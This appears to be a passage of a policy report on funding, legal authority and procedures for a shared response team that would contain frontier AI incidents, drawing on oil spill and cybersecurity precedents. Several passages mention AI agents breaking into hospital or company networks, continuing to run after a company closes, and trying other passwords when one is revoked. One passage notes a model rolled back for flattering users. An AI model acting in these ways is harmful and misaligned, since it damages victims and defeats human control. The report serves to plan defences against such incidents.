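| Response plan requirement | It cannot operate without equivalent cover | Lawmakers and a regulator | It may buy the weakest cover allowed |
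| Compulsory levy | It pays anyway | Lawmakers | The levy can lapse or miss some firms |
| Insurance or procurement conditions | It loses cover or customers | Insurers and buyers | Some developers need neither |
| Recovering costs afterwards | It has to repay what the team spent | The organisation and courts | Nobody may find it, or it may have no money |

### Refusing help or charging more for it

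Refusing to help a non-member would mostly hurt other people, whereas leaving a defaulter's cable broken mostly hurts the defaulter. Suppose a non-member's agent is disrupting hospitals at a cost of $10 million a day, and the shared team could stop it five days sooner for $1 million. Refusing would protect a $6 million standing charge but cost the hospitals $50 million. Public anger would also hurt the organisation's members. They would probably give in and send the team, and the non-member would know this in advance.

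The organisation can avoid some of this problem by always helping victims, whoever made the model. It could reserve other services for members, such as drills, spare computing power and responders who already know the developer's systems. A non-member would then get a slower and worse response, but victims such as hospitals would not have to wait for an argument about fees to be settled.

The organisation could charge non-members more for help with their own systems, but the surcharge would have to be very large to remove the advantage of staying out. A developer that saves $6 million a year by not joining, and has a 10 per cent chance of an incident each year, would break even only if each call-out cost it $60 million more than a member would pay.

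A developer facing that bill might hide its problem for another week. A more practical price would be $18 million, which covers the full cost of the response plus three years of missed standing charges. On average this would cost the developer only $1.8 million a year, so it would still save money by staying out. Charging non-members more is fair, but it won't persuade many of them to join.

### Conditions set by regulators, insurers and customers

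A response plan requirement like the one in the 1990 Act would raise A far above the standing charge. If a month's delay to a new model would cost a developer $100 million, the developer has an obvious reason to pay $6 million.

However, a vague law might not help much, because a developer could meet it with a cheap retainer from a contractor that had promised the same few investigators to all its clients. The law should specify how quickly people must arrive, what they must be able to do and how many clients can call on them at once. It should also let developers buy cover from other suppliers, so that the shared organisation cannot charge whatever it likes.

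Insurers could apply similar pressure without a new law. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer already requires its members to belong to INPO. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an industry mutual for frontier developers, a non-profit insurer owned by the companies it covers. The mutual could offer cheaper cover to companies that fund a response team, or refuse to cover those that don't.

Catastrophe bonds are another possible source of pressure. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require frontier developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. Investors would then have a reason to ask who would respond to an incident.

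However, insurers may not be able to price the worst incidents. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists several obstacles, including the difficulty of seeing how models work and the number of products that depend on the same few models. One failure could spread through many industries and produce thousands of claims at once. This would strain an insurer, just as a flaw common to many firms would strain a shared response team.

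Tomei and colleagues also see procurement as a way to influence AI companies. Governments, banks and hospitals could buy models only from developers with adequate response cover. This might be the fastest remedy, because a large buyer can change its contracts without waiting for lawmakers. This approach would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away.

### How oil levies work

The IOPC Funds are two intergovernmental organisations that compensate people harmed by oil spills from tankers. Money comes from three sources in turn:

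1. The shipowner pays first, even if neither the ship nor its crew was at fault. The size of the ship normally limits how much the owner owes, and an insurer guarantees that amount.
2. If this isn't enough, the 1992 Fund raises the total available to about $271 million, at August 2024 exchange rates.
3. In countries that have also joined the Supplementary Fund, the total can reach about $1 billion.

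Companies that receive oil by sea finance both funds. A company pays only if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes in a year, which spares small importers. More than 430 companies contribute to the 1992 Fund. Member governments (122 in 2024) meet twice a year to decide how much to collect and which claims to pay.

The funds had paid more than £770 million in compensation for more than 150 incidents since 1978. They can reimburse clean-up costs, but they don't keep a response fleet. An AI levy of this kind would compensate victims, but it would not produce trained responders unless governments also let it fund readiness.

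The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is closer to what an AI team would need, because it provides immediate money for federal responses. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*, refinery operators pay a tax that goes into the fund on the crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on petroleum products. Collecting from refineries is much easier than collecting from every driver who buys petrol. An AI levy could similarly collect from the few cloud companies that rent out most of the chips.

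The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) describes a $1.5 billion limit on what the fund can spend on one incident, which prevents a single disaster from emptying it. That is far less than the roughly $67 billion that BP and other companies paid over Deepwater Horizon. They paid directly, so the fund did not have to, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left far more of the bill to others.

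The tax has been unreliable. It began in 1990 at 5 cents a barrel and lapsed at the end of 1994. Congress brought it back in 2006, let it lapse for all of 2019, then revived it at 9 cents. It expired again on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), and Congress does not appear to have restored it. *Trump Congress Gifted Big Oil Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer*, a protest at the lapse by the advocacy group PEER, says the tax had raised about $500 million a year.

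The fund could survive the lapse because it held $9.6 billion in September 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had recently been spending. A new AI fund would not start with such a balance. If it earned 4 per cent, it would need $750 million to cover a $30 million budget from interest alone. That is roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in a week. An endowment would protect the team if members later left, but it would also give members less power to stop wasteful spending.

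The American fund can pay to clean up any kind of oil, but the tax authorities decided in 2011 that crude from oil sands was exempt from the tax that finances the fund. An AI fund could easily repeat this mistake by covering incidents that involve any model while charging only companies that sell access to closed models.

### Recovering the cost afterwards

The Coast Guard tries to recover what the trust fund spends from whoever caused the spill. In recent years it has collected about $7 million to $14 million a year. In nearly half of spills, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party. Some leaking facilities are abandoned or uninsured, and the law limits how much many companies owe.

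An AI response team would face similar problems. When Hugging Face contained the agents that had broken in, it did not know whose they were. If a criminal had run a copied open-weight model, there might have been nobody to bill.

Stricter liability would help a response organisation recover its costs when it knows who was responsible for an incident. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter AI rules, wants frontier developers to be liable for catastrophic harm even if nobody can prove negligence. It argues that victims cannot obtain that proof because the company holds the evidence. A response organisation would have the same difficulty proving negligence.

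Even if the organisation recovered the full cost of every response, that money would not pay for readiness. It arrives months or years after an incident, and a year without incidents brings in nothing. The organisation should recover costs where it can and put the money into the reserve, but it should not rely on that money to pay salaries.

### Developers that are hard to charge

**Open-weight developers** may earn little from models that can do a lot of damage. Epoch AI reported in October that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If these eight companies split the $30 million budget by revenue, the six Chinese firms would together pay about $2.7 million.

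A charge on cloud companies that run open-weight models would raise more and be easier to collect. But it would miss people who run a model on their own computers, and the cloud companies would pass some of the cost on to ordinary customers. Public money would probably have to cover the rest.

Foreign developers may be unable to join even if they want to. A Chinese developer, for example, would probably need official approval before it let a foreign team read its logs. Chinese authorities already have a formal role in AI safety. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes rules that require many generative AI providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. China's national CERT also helped write the country's AI safety framework.

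Chinese developers that do not join will still matter to the response team. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. An agreement between the response organisation and the Chinese CERT may be more realistic than membership. Each side could pass on warnings and shut down agents running in its own country without paying into the same fund.

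Small developers should be able to call the team without paying a full share. The IOPC Funds' threshold, measured in tonnes of oil, is a good precedent, but AI has no exact equivalent measure. A developer with few customers could still train a dangerous model, so the threshold should depend on capability as well as size. 李 reports that the planned Standards Authority might take this approach by bringing developers outside the first round under its standards later if their models become capable enough.

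Charging businesses that only use another company's model would be harder to justify. The Future of Life Institute accuses frontier developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. A standing charge on these smaller companies would make them pay for a risk they have little power to reduce.

**Insolvent developers** may need help when they can no longer pay for it. Their staff could leave while their agents are still running on rented machines. The organisation should collect the standing charge in advance and require either insurance or a deposit for response bills. If the insurance or deposit runs out, the reserve should pay, because the team cannot sensibly stop mid-incident to wait for a bankruptcy court. With $15 million, the reserve could cover one unpaid bill of $10 million, but probably not two.

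### Whether a shared team makes developers careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. A developer might spend less on preventing accidents if it knew that an expert team would limit the damage. This effect is probably small, because the team wouldn't pay for the remaining harm, and the developer would still face lawsuits, lost customers and questions from governments.

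A developer is more likely to cut its own response staff and expect the shared team to replace them. This would be dangerous, because often nobody outside the company can stop its agents. Membership should therefore require some in-house capacity, including a person on duty at all times with authority to shut down a model. The organisation could also give members a few free days of help and then charge for the rest, as Oil Spill Response Limited does.

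It would be better to raise a developer's standing charge for poor preparation than for repeated calls to the team. Poor preparation could include missing logs, a failed drill or a serious fault that the developer has not fixed since its last incident. Charging more for repeated calls would penalise developers for calling early, including when the call turns out to be a false alarm. A 25 per cent surcharge on a $6 million standing charge is only $1.5 million, which won't worry a large developer. Telling the other members' chief executives about it might have more effect.

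### Making developers liable for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the whole industry help pay for a catastrophe when the responsible company cannot. He argues that a developer that can't pay for the worst damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. He adds that each company fears falling behind if it slows down to be careful, and that regulators are too slow to keep up.

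If a developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $40 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $60 billion, in proportion to their estimated risk. One with a quarter of the group's risk would owe $15 billion. Friedman suggests estimating risk from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He expects companies to watch each other more closely, share safety tools and set up mutual insurance.

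The proposal creates a moral hazard, since a reckless company could leave part of the bill to its rivals. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he acknowledges that bankruptcy could be harmful if the company were about to make an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous buyer acquired its technology. The law could instead set a fixed trigger for the rivals' payments and treat them as loans. Friedman also points out that moral hazard exists already, because victims bear whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. His scheme would shift that cost to companies that can do something about the risk.

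This is a good answer as far as it goes, but there are other objections:

- **The formula doesn't measure care.** A developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same, while one that halved its computing power would owe less. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to verify companies' claims. A better formula would need the documentation they propose.
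- **One failure could cause several.** A bill for $15 billion might bankrupt a smaller developer that had done nothing wrong, leaving the others to owe even more.
- **The industry may not have enough money.** Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, at the rates You and Bye report, is less than 1 per cent of that.
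- **Courts have to find someone liable first.** Friedman accepts that companies would have little to fear from his scheme if this rarely happened.

Shared liability would also complicate a response team's funding, because developers would benefit from the team whether or not they had paid for it. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing $15 billion for a rival's catastrophe, an expected cost of $15 million a year. If the team halved that liability, it would save each developer an average of $7.5 million a year.

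In the free-riding example, shared liability raises S from $5 million to $12.5 million. Two members would then keep the organisation open on their own, paying $15 million each, because each would still gain $1.5 million. The other three companies could safely stay out. The organisation would be worth more to every company, but the number paying for it would fall from four to two.

The law could correct this by assigning a larger share of the liability to developers that don't help to fund a response team. With the team in place, the expected cost is $7.5 million a year, so a 30 per cent surcharge would cost a developer that doesn't contribute $2.25 million. Adding the $4 million value of guaranteed access brings the total to $6.25 million, just above the $6 million standing charge, so all five developers would have a reason to pay.

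## Settling the law before the team is called

A response team with money and staff could still spend the first days of an incident waiting for lawyers. Rival developers would want to know whether competition law lets them work together, and victims would want to know who pays if the responders make things worse. The rules below are mainly American and European. The clauses and exclusions suggested for an AI team are this report's own proposals, and the team's founders would need legal advice in every country where it worked.

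### What rivals may do together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat the worst of these, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that benefit consumers enough, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

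Sharing the cost of an emergency team should pass either test fairly easily, because AI developers don't compete to sell emergency response. Exchanging technical details of an attack is also fairly safe. According to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that year that competitors may share genuine threat information if they have safeguards against exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as prices, output and business plans. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest giving sensitive data to a "clean team", a restricted group that passes on only what others need.

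The risk ratings in this table are judgements:

| Activity | Antitrust risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Paying jointly for responders and tools | Low | Let any developer join on published terms |
| Sharing signs of an attack or a flaw | Low | Share technical data only |
| Basing charges on revenue or computing power | Moderate | Have an outside auditor collect the figures |
| Agreeing not to recruit one another's experts | High | Leave it out, or limit it to staff on loan |
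| Pausing models together | High if binding | Let each developer decide alone |
| Agreeing on prices or release dates | Very high | Ban the subject from meetings |

Members could easily overlook the legal limits on agreements not to hire each other's staff. Developers that lend engineers to the team will worry about losing them to a rival, and may want such an agreement. American prosecutors have treated some of these agreements as crimes. A narrower agreement not to recruit a borrowed engineer during the loan is easier to defend, because the loan might not happen without it.

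Joint pauses carry the most legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI lab publicly agreed. Six days later, subscribers sued all four companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

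A response team could create the same problem by accident. Suppose it finds a flaw in five companies' models, and the five agree on a conference call to withdraw them until 1 March. According to Lawfare, the antitrust risk of a pause depends on how much commitment it requires, and a pause that each developer chooses for itself raises little concern. The team should therefore send its findings to each developer separately and let each decide what to do. The developers can agree on when to publish a warning about the flaw, but not on when to re-release their models. If they all have to stop at once, a government should order it.

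Amodei also asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some safety conversations between companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The founders of a response organisation would benefit from keeping it separate from the campaign for a slowdown, since its ordinary work probably needs no exemption.

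They would still lack up-to-date guidance. The American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). They were still working on the replacement in July. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour for collaborators with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent. This would be little use to an organisation that hopes to include all the leading developers.

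The founders could instead ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, and that companies working together informally can't usually register under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Both objections are good ones for fast-moving research but weaker for a response organisation, which would have a formal contract and could ask for the letter a year before it opened. If it qualified for registration, a successful plaintiff could recover only actual damages rather than the usual triple.

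### A useful law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies share information about cyber threats with each other and the government, with some protection from lawsuits. Its antitrust protection also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cyber threat, so it should apply to much of what a response team does. But the threat has to be to an information system, so an AI agent breaking into a company's network would qualify, but a chatbot explaining how to make a dangerous biological virus would not.

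The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. Congress has since extended it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

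A response organisation should therefore be able to work without the Act. Its contract could list what members will keep sharing during a lapse, such as malicious code and the addresses an attacker used, with personal data removed. The 2014 antitrust statement doesn't expire, but it is only guidance and doesn't protect anyone from private lawsuits.

### Who pays when responders cause damage

Under American oil spill law, responders generally don't have to pay for damage they cause while following the national response plan or federal instructions. The main exceptions are:

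- the company responsible for the spill
- deaths and personal injuries
- gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct.

The company responsible for the spill has to pay for whatever the law excuses the responder from paying. Victims can therefore still claim compensation.

After Deepwater Horizon, clean-up workers and coastal residents sued the Marine Spill Response Corporation and other contractors, claiming that oil and dispersant had made them ill. The statutory immunity doesn't cover injuries, so the contractors needed another defence. In 2012 Judge Carl Barbier dismissed the claims against Nalco, which made the dispersant, because they conflicted with federal control of the response. In 2016 he ruled that the clean-up contractors shared the government's immunity when they acted under its direction. The plaintiffs had too little evidence that the contractors had disobeyed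 instructions.

The contractors won, largely because the government had been in command, but only after years of litigation. An AI response team working under a private contract couldn't rely on that defence. No national plan for AI incidents has the same legal status either, so a court would have no agreed standard for judging the team's work. The voluntary practices that American agencies published in October 2026 might be a starting point for one.

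An AI statute would have to specify who is responsible for an incident. The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* makes the owner or operator responsible for most ships and facilities. If a facility is abandoned, the responsible party is whoever would have been responsible just before. With AI, one company may train a model, another may run an agent based on it, and a third may rent out the computers the agent runs on. The company running the agent seems the best default because it can usually stop the agent, but the developer should share the cost if a defect in the model caused the harm. A similar rule on abandonment would cover agents that keep running after a company closes.

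The immunity should not cover:

- the company responsible for the incident, including its staff when they work alongside the team
- gross negligence or wilful misconduct
- entry into a computer system without permission
- use of confidential information for any other purpose
- paid work after the emergency, such as rebuilding a victim's network.

Personal injury is harder. Suppose a response team disconnects a hospital's network to stop an agent, and a patient dies because a doctor can't see their allergy record. If Congress copied the oil law, the family could sue the team over a decision it had to make within minutes. If Congress gave the team full immunity and did nothing else, the family might get no compensation. It would be better to protect the team but let the family claim from the company responsible for the agent. A public fund would have to pay if nobody could identify that company.

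Until there is such a law, the developer that calls the team could agree to cover claims against the team, and members could promise not to sue it over ordinary mistakes. But a contract between developers doesn't stop a patient or an outside company from suing. The team would need liability insurance before its first call-out, and insurers may charge a lot for a risk with so little history, so the illustrative budget's $3 million for offices, security and insurance may be too low.

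### Letting outsiders see confidential material

Two leading developers have recently given outsiders deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

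These agreements are strong evidence that some outsiders can work safely inside a frontier developer. They are weaker evidence that a company would admit a rival's engineers, or strangers at two hours' notice. Even narrow redaction rights can let a company withhold a lot of information. In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

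A response team could accept similar redactions in its public report if the independent director approves them. Warnings to victims should be exempt from redactions and delays if they contain only what a victim needs to find and stop the attack. Otherwise, a company could use a clause meant to protect research secrets to delay an urgent warning.

**Weights and logs.** Responders will rarely need their own copy of a model's weights, because they can usually run the model on the developer's computers while the developer's staff watch. They will need logs, though, and these may contain users' private conversations. Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), a law firm, pointed out that American law generally prohibits communications providers from disclosing the content of messages, with no express exception for cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 later created a route for sharing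 threat information, but companies must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. It's unclear how far the older rules apply to conversations with a chatbot.

EU data protection law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data and mentions CERTs by name. The team would still have to collect only what it needs and have a lawful way to send European data to the United States. It could avoid some of these problems by searching the logs on the developer's premises and taking away only the results.

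**Legal privilege.** Developers' lawyers will want to keep the team's findings out of court. In the United States, privilege can protect work that investigators do to help lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank claimed privilege over a report by the security company Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand it over, partly because Mandiant was already on retainer and would probably have written a similar report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The same reasoning could make it harder to claim privilege for a standing team's reports, since the team exists to do such work routinely.

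The founders should assume that opponents in court will be able to obtain the team's factual report. A developer that wants confidential legal advice can hire separate investigators through its lawyers, as the retailer Target did after a breach in 2013. This is worth the extra cost because lawyers who direct the response team may tell it to write down as little as possible, and other developers would then learn less from the incident.

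Engineers borrowed from one company may learn how a rival trains its models, and they will still know it when they go back, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Borrowed staff should therefore work on the victim's machines where possible, and on a rival's systems only if the rival has approved them individually. They could also promise not to work on a competing product for six months afterwards, and their employer could promise not to ask what they saw. Responders and their employers will also need rules against trading shares, since they may learn of a serious incident before investors do.

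### What a private team may not do

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access other people's computers without authorisation, and has no general exception for self-defence. A response team that traced an attacking agent to a stranger's server couldn't legally break in and delete the agent, even with the password. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits "defensive measures", but not ones that give unauthorised access to an outsider's system or substantially harm it. Many other countries have similar laws.

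This restriction is sensible, though it can be frustrating in an emergency. The server might belong to a hospital that the agent has broken into, and deleting files could destroy patient records or evidence. The team might also have identified the wrong computer.

| Step | Whose permission the team needs |
|---|---|
| Examine or disconnect a victim's server | The victim's |
| Stop an agent on the developer's systems | The developer's |
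| Shut down a machine rented from a cloud company | The customer's, or the cloud company's if its contract allows |
| Take over an internet address an agent uses for instructions | The owner's or registry's, or a court order |
| Delete a stolen model from a stranger's computer | The owner's, or action by the police with a warrant |
| Make an unwilling developer stop its model | None is enough: a court or an agency with legal power has to order it |

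Courts can sometimes act quickly. In 2010 Microsoft obtained an order to disable internet addresses that criminals used to control a network of infected computers. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private computers in the United States without first asking the owners. A private team would not have the authority to do this, but it could find the machines, prepare the evidence and test the removal method.

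It's less clear who could order an American developer to switch off a model. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) names several laws that might help, including the Defense Production Act and laws on exports and economic emergencies, but concludes that strong oversight would almost certainly require new legislation. None of these laws was designed to stop a runaway agent, and lawyers could argue for days about whether one applied. A narrow emergency power, with a court hearing soon after its use, would be safer than improvising.

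Computers abroad add another delay, because an American warrant doesn't authorise anyone to access them. Members of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point available around the clock. This helps police preserve evidence quickly, but formal requests to hand it over can still take months.

### Agreements to sign before an incident

1. **Membership contract:** the standing charge, the rules for call-outs, access to each developer's systems, and what happens if a member refuses access.
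2. **Antitrust protocol:** what members may discuss, a lawyer at joint meetings, and a ban on discussing prices or release dates. The founders should attach any business review letter they obtain.
3. **Information-sharing agreement:** what members share, who may see it, and what continues if the 2015 Act lapses. It can build on the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.
4. **Liability agreement and insurance:** who covers claims against the team, up to what limit, and with which exclusions.
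5. **Confidentiality and data agreement:** access to models and logs, deletion dates, limits on redactions, and immediate warnings to victims.
6. **Loan agreement for each outside expert:** the employer's consent, conflicts of interest, share trading and restrictions on later work.
7. **Standard consent form for victims:** permission to examine and disconnect named systems. A hospital should be able to sign it in minutes.
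8. **Agreements with cloud companies and internet registries:** what evidence they need before shutting something down, and who answers at night.
9. **Agreements with public agencies in each main country:** who can seek a warrant or give an order, and how the team passes on evidence. Members' legal duties to report incidents should remain their own.

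## Running a response from first alert to final report

Even after every contract is signed, the people on duty need to know who acts first, who decides and how long they have. Three published outlines cover parts of this, but none was written for a team that several companies share.

### Three published outlines

In August 2026 a writer on an online forum sketched a plan for responding to a frontier AI incident in its first 72 hours and asked for criticism. Under this plan, the developer spends the first six hours saving logs and recording model versions, before anyone settles on an explanation. By hour 24 it writes a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, and an independent evaluator checks it. On the second day experts diagnose the problem, and officials decide whether to halt access to the model or warn other developers. The third day is mostly for informing the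 public.

The sketch sensibly has experts diagnose and officials decide, but its second-day warning to other developers comes too late if an agent is still breaking into computers. The sketch describes its periods as shifts in emphasis, so a team could warn people earlier and still follow the rest of it.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets a tighter reporting deadline for the scheme of "national security cases" described earlier. A developer would have to notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, then examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. But the regime covers only models that the public can use. It would not have covered any of the three incidents from the summer of 2026, which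 involved testing or internal use.

China's Emergency Response Law has four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and helping people recover and rebuild. The 2025 guidelines apply these phases to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A response team is more like a fire escape, because it acts once an emergency has begun. The recovery phase is still a useful addition to the 72-hour sketch, which ends before anyone has restarted the model or paid the costs.

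### Eleven steps

The steps below draw on these outlines and on how oil, cable and computer-security organisations work. The roles and time limits are original proposals.

| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | Duty officer at the company that notices | Wake a manager within 15 minutes | Staff assume it is a glitch | Similar alerts turn up unanswered |
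| 2. Preserve evidence | Evidence lead at each affected company | Stop automatic deletion within an hour | Someone rebuilds a machine before copying it | The logs have gaps |
| 3. Call-out | Duty officer calls, team's duty manager answers | Call within two hours of the alert, answer within ten minutes | Executives fear publicity | The press office knew before the team did |
| 4. Severity rating | Team's director | Within an hour of the call, then every six hours | Nobody revises the first guess | The rating stays the same as victims multiply |
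| 5. Containment | Developer's incident commander | Within an hour of recognising the agent | Managers give conflicting orders, or miss a second copy | Activity continues after the all-clear |
| 6. Help for victims | Team's field leader | By phone within an hour, on site within 24 | Responders wait for a signature | The victim's staff are still alone the next day |
| 7. Warning other firms | Team's director | Within four hours of the call | The warning teaches attackers | Strangers start using the same method |
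| 8. Notice to authorities | Legal officer at each company | Within 24 hours of discovery | Each company thinks another has done it | An agency learns of the incident from the news |
| 9. Return to service | Senior executive at the developer | When the tests pass | Lost sales hurry the decision | The behaviour comes back |
| 10. Recovery of costs | Team's finance officer | Bill within 30 days | The developer disputes the work | Nobody signed the daily cost sheets |
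| 11. Review | Panel that the independent directors appoint | Timeline in 30 days, findings in 90 | The panel stops at a technical cause | No manager's decision appears in the findings |

Some steps overlap. A developer that recognises its own agent should stop it at once, even if the director hasn't rated the incident yet.

### Calling early and keeping the evidence

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it internally. A company in that position may worry about headlines or want to be certain before reporting. Its duty officer should therefore be able to call the response team without asking an executive, and the team should keep the call confidential unless other people are in danger.

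Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. Responders can usually copy a server before disconnecting it if copying takes five minutes, but if it takes three hours and the agent is deleting patient records, they should disconnect the server and accept that they may lose some evidence. The developer should pause the agent without deleting it and cancel all its passwords at the same time, because an agent that loses one password may try another.

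Some developers already have part of this capacity. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it could roll back a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It had rolled back GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had tested a worldwide rollback within 12 hours and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

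These are the companies' own answers. Twelve hours would also be far too long to wait if an agent were damaging a hospital's records, though a developer can normally stop one agent much faster than it can replace a model for all users. Rolling back to an older version does not help if that version has the same flaw.

### Rating severity and choosing between calls

China's guidelines have four levels of severity. A response team could manage with three, because the rating mainly determines how many people to send:

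- **Level 1:** lives or essential services are in danger. The director sends everyone available and telephones the authorities immediately.
- **Level 2:** an agent or attacker is still active, but nobody knows of any danger to life. The director sends up to half the team.
- **Level 3:** the activity has stopped, but victims need help or an explanation. Two responders work by phone.

If two callers want the same people, the director should compare their cases in this order:

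1. Is anyone's life in danger?
2. Is there harm that responders could still stop?
3. Could the harm spread to others?
4. How well could the caller cope alone?
5. Who called first?

The size of a member's contribution doesn't affect where responders go, though it did under the Atlantic cable owners' rule. The second caller should still get help from two people by phone. The director should write down the reason for each choice, since an executive whose company isn't chosen will probably call a board member to complain. If responders then change sites and the record contains no new facts, the complaint probably caused the move.

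### Who is in charge

American spill responders use unified command to limit conflicts between the organisations running a response. It comes from the Incident Command System, which firefighters developed after the California wildfires of 1970, when agencies fighting the same fires could not coordinate. In a coastal oil spill, a Coast Guard officer, a state official and a manager from the responsible company lead the response together. They agree on one set of objectives and one written plan for the next work period, often 12 or 24 hours. A single operations chief turns the plan into orders, so crews don't receive three sets of instructions. If the leaders can't agree, the Coast Guard officer decides.

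This would have prevented some of the confusion after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, when the two companies' plans did not refer to each other. It doesn't remove political pressure, though. The national commission on Deepwater Horizon found that responders had placed many miles of floating barriers to satisfy local politicians, with too little regard for where the barriers would do the most good.

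For AI, the developer's incident commander, the victim's security chief and the team's director could share command in the same way, with one plan every six hours and one operations chief. But no law gives any of them the last word, so the membership contract and the victim's consent form would have to divide it:

- The developer decides about its own models and accounts.
- The victim decides about its own machines.
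- The director decides about the team's people, the severity rating and warnings.
- A public official decides only what a law allows that official to order.

The third of these powers matters most in the first hours, because nobody may know yet whose agent is responsible. Until a developer recognises the agent as its own, the director has to coordinate alone.

California may give officials a stronger role. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If they become law, they would give a state official the final say over an unwilling developer, much as the Coast Guard has over an oil company.

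### Warning people without teaching attackers

A useful warning tells people what to look for, and a careless one tells them how to do it. The August sketch suggests giving each audience only the information it needs. A shared team could send three messages:

1. **To every developer and affected service:** the addresses, account names and sequence of commands to search for, with a deadline for replying yes or no.
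2. **To developers whose models may have the flaw:** the steps that reproduce it. These go to two named people at each company, over a secure channel.
3. **To the public:** what has happened, what users should do and when to expect the next update.

The director should assume that the second message will eventually leak, as news of the PHP flaws did. If strangers begin to use the method, the team should publish protective advice straight away, even if some developers haven't finished their fixes.

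A warning can also be too cautious. For example, "Watch for unusual agent behaviour" doesn't tell an engineer what to search for. The director will notice the problem when the deadline passes and few developers have replied.

### Legal reporting deadlines

As of December 2026, the main deadlines for frontier developers are:

| Rules | Status | Deadline | How a call-out affects the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
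| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The team's findings may count as the discovery |
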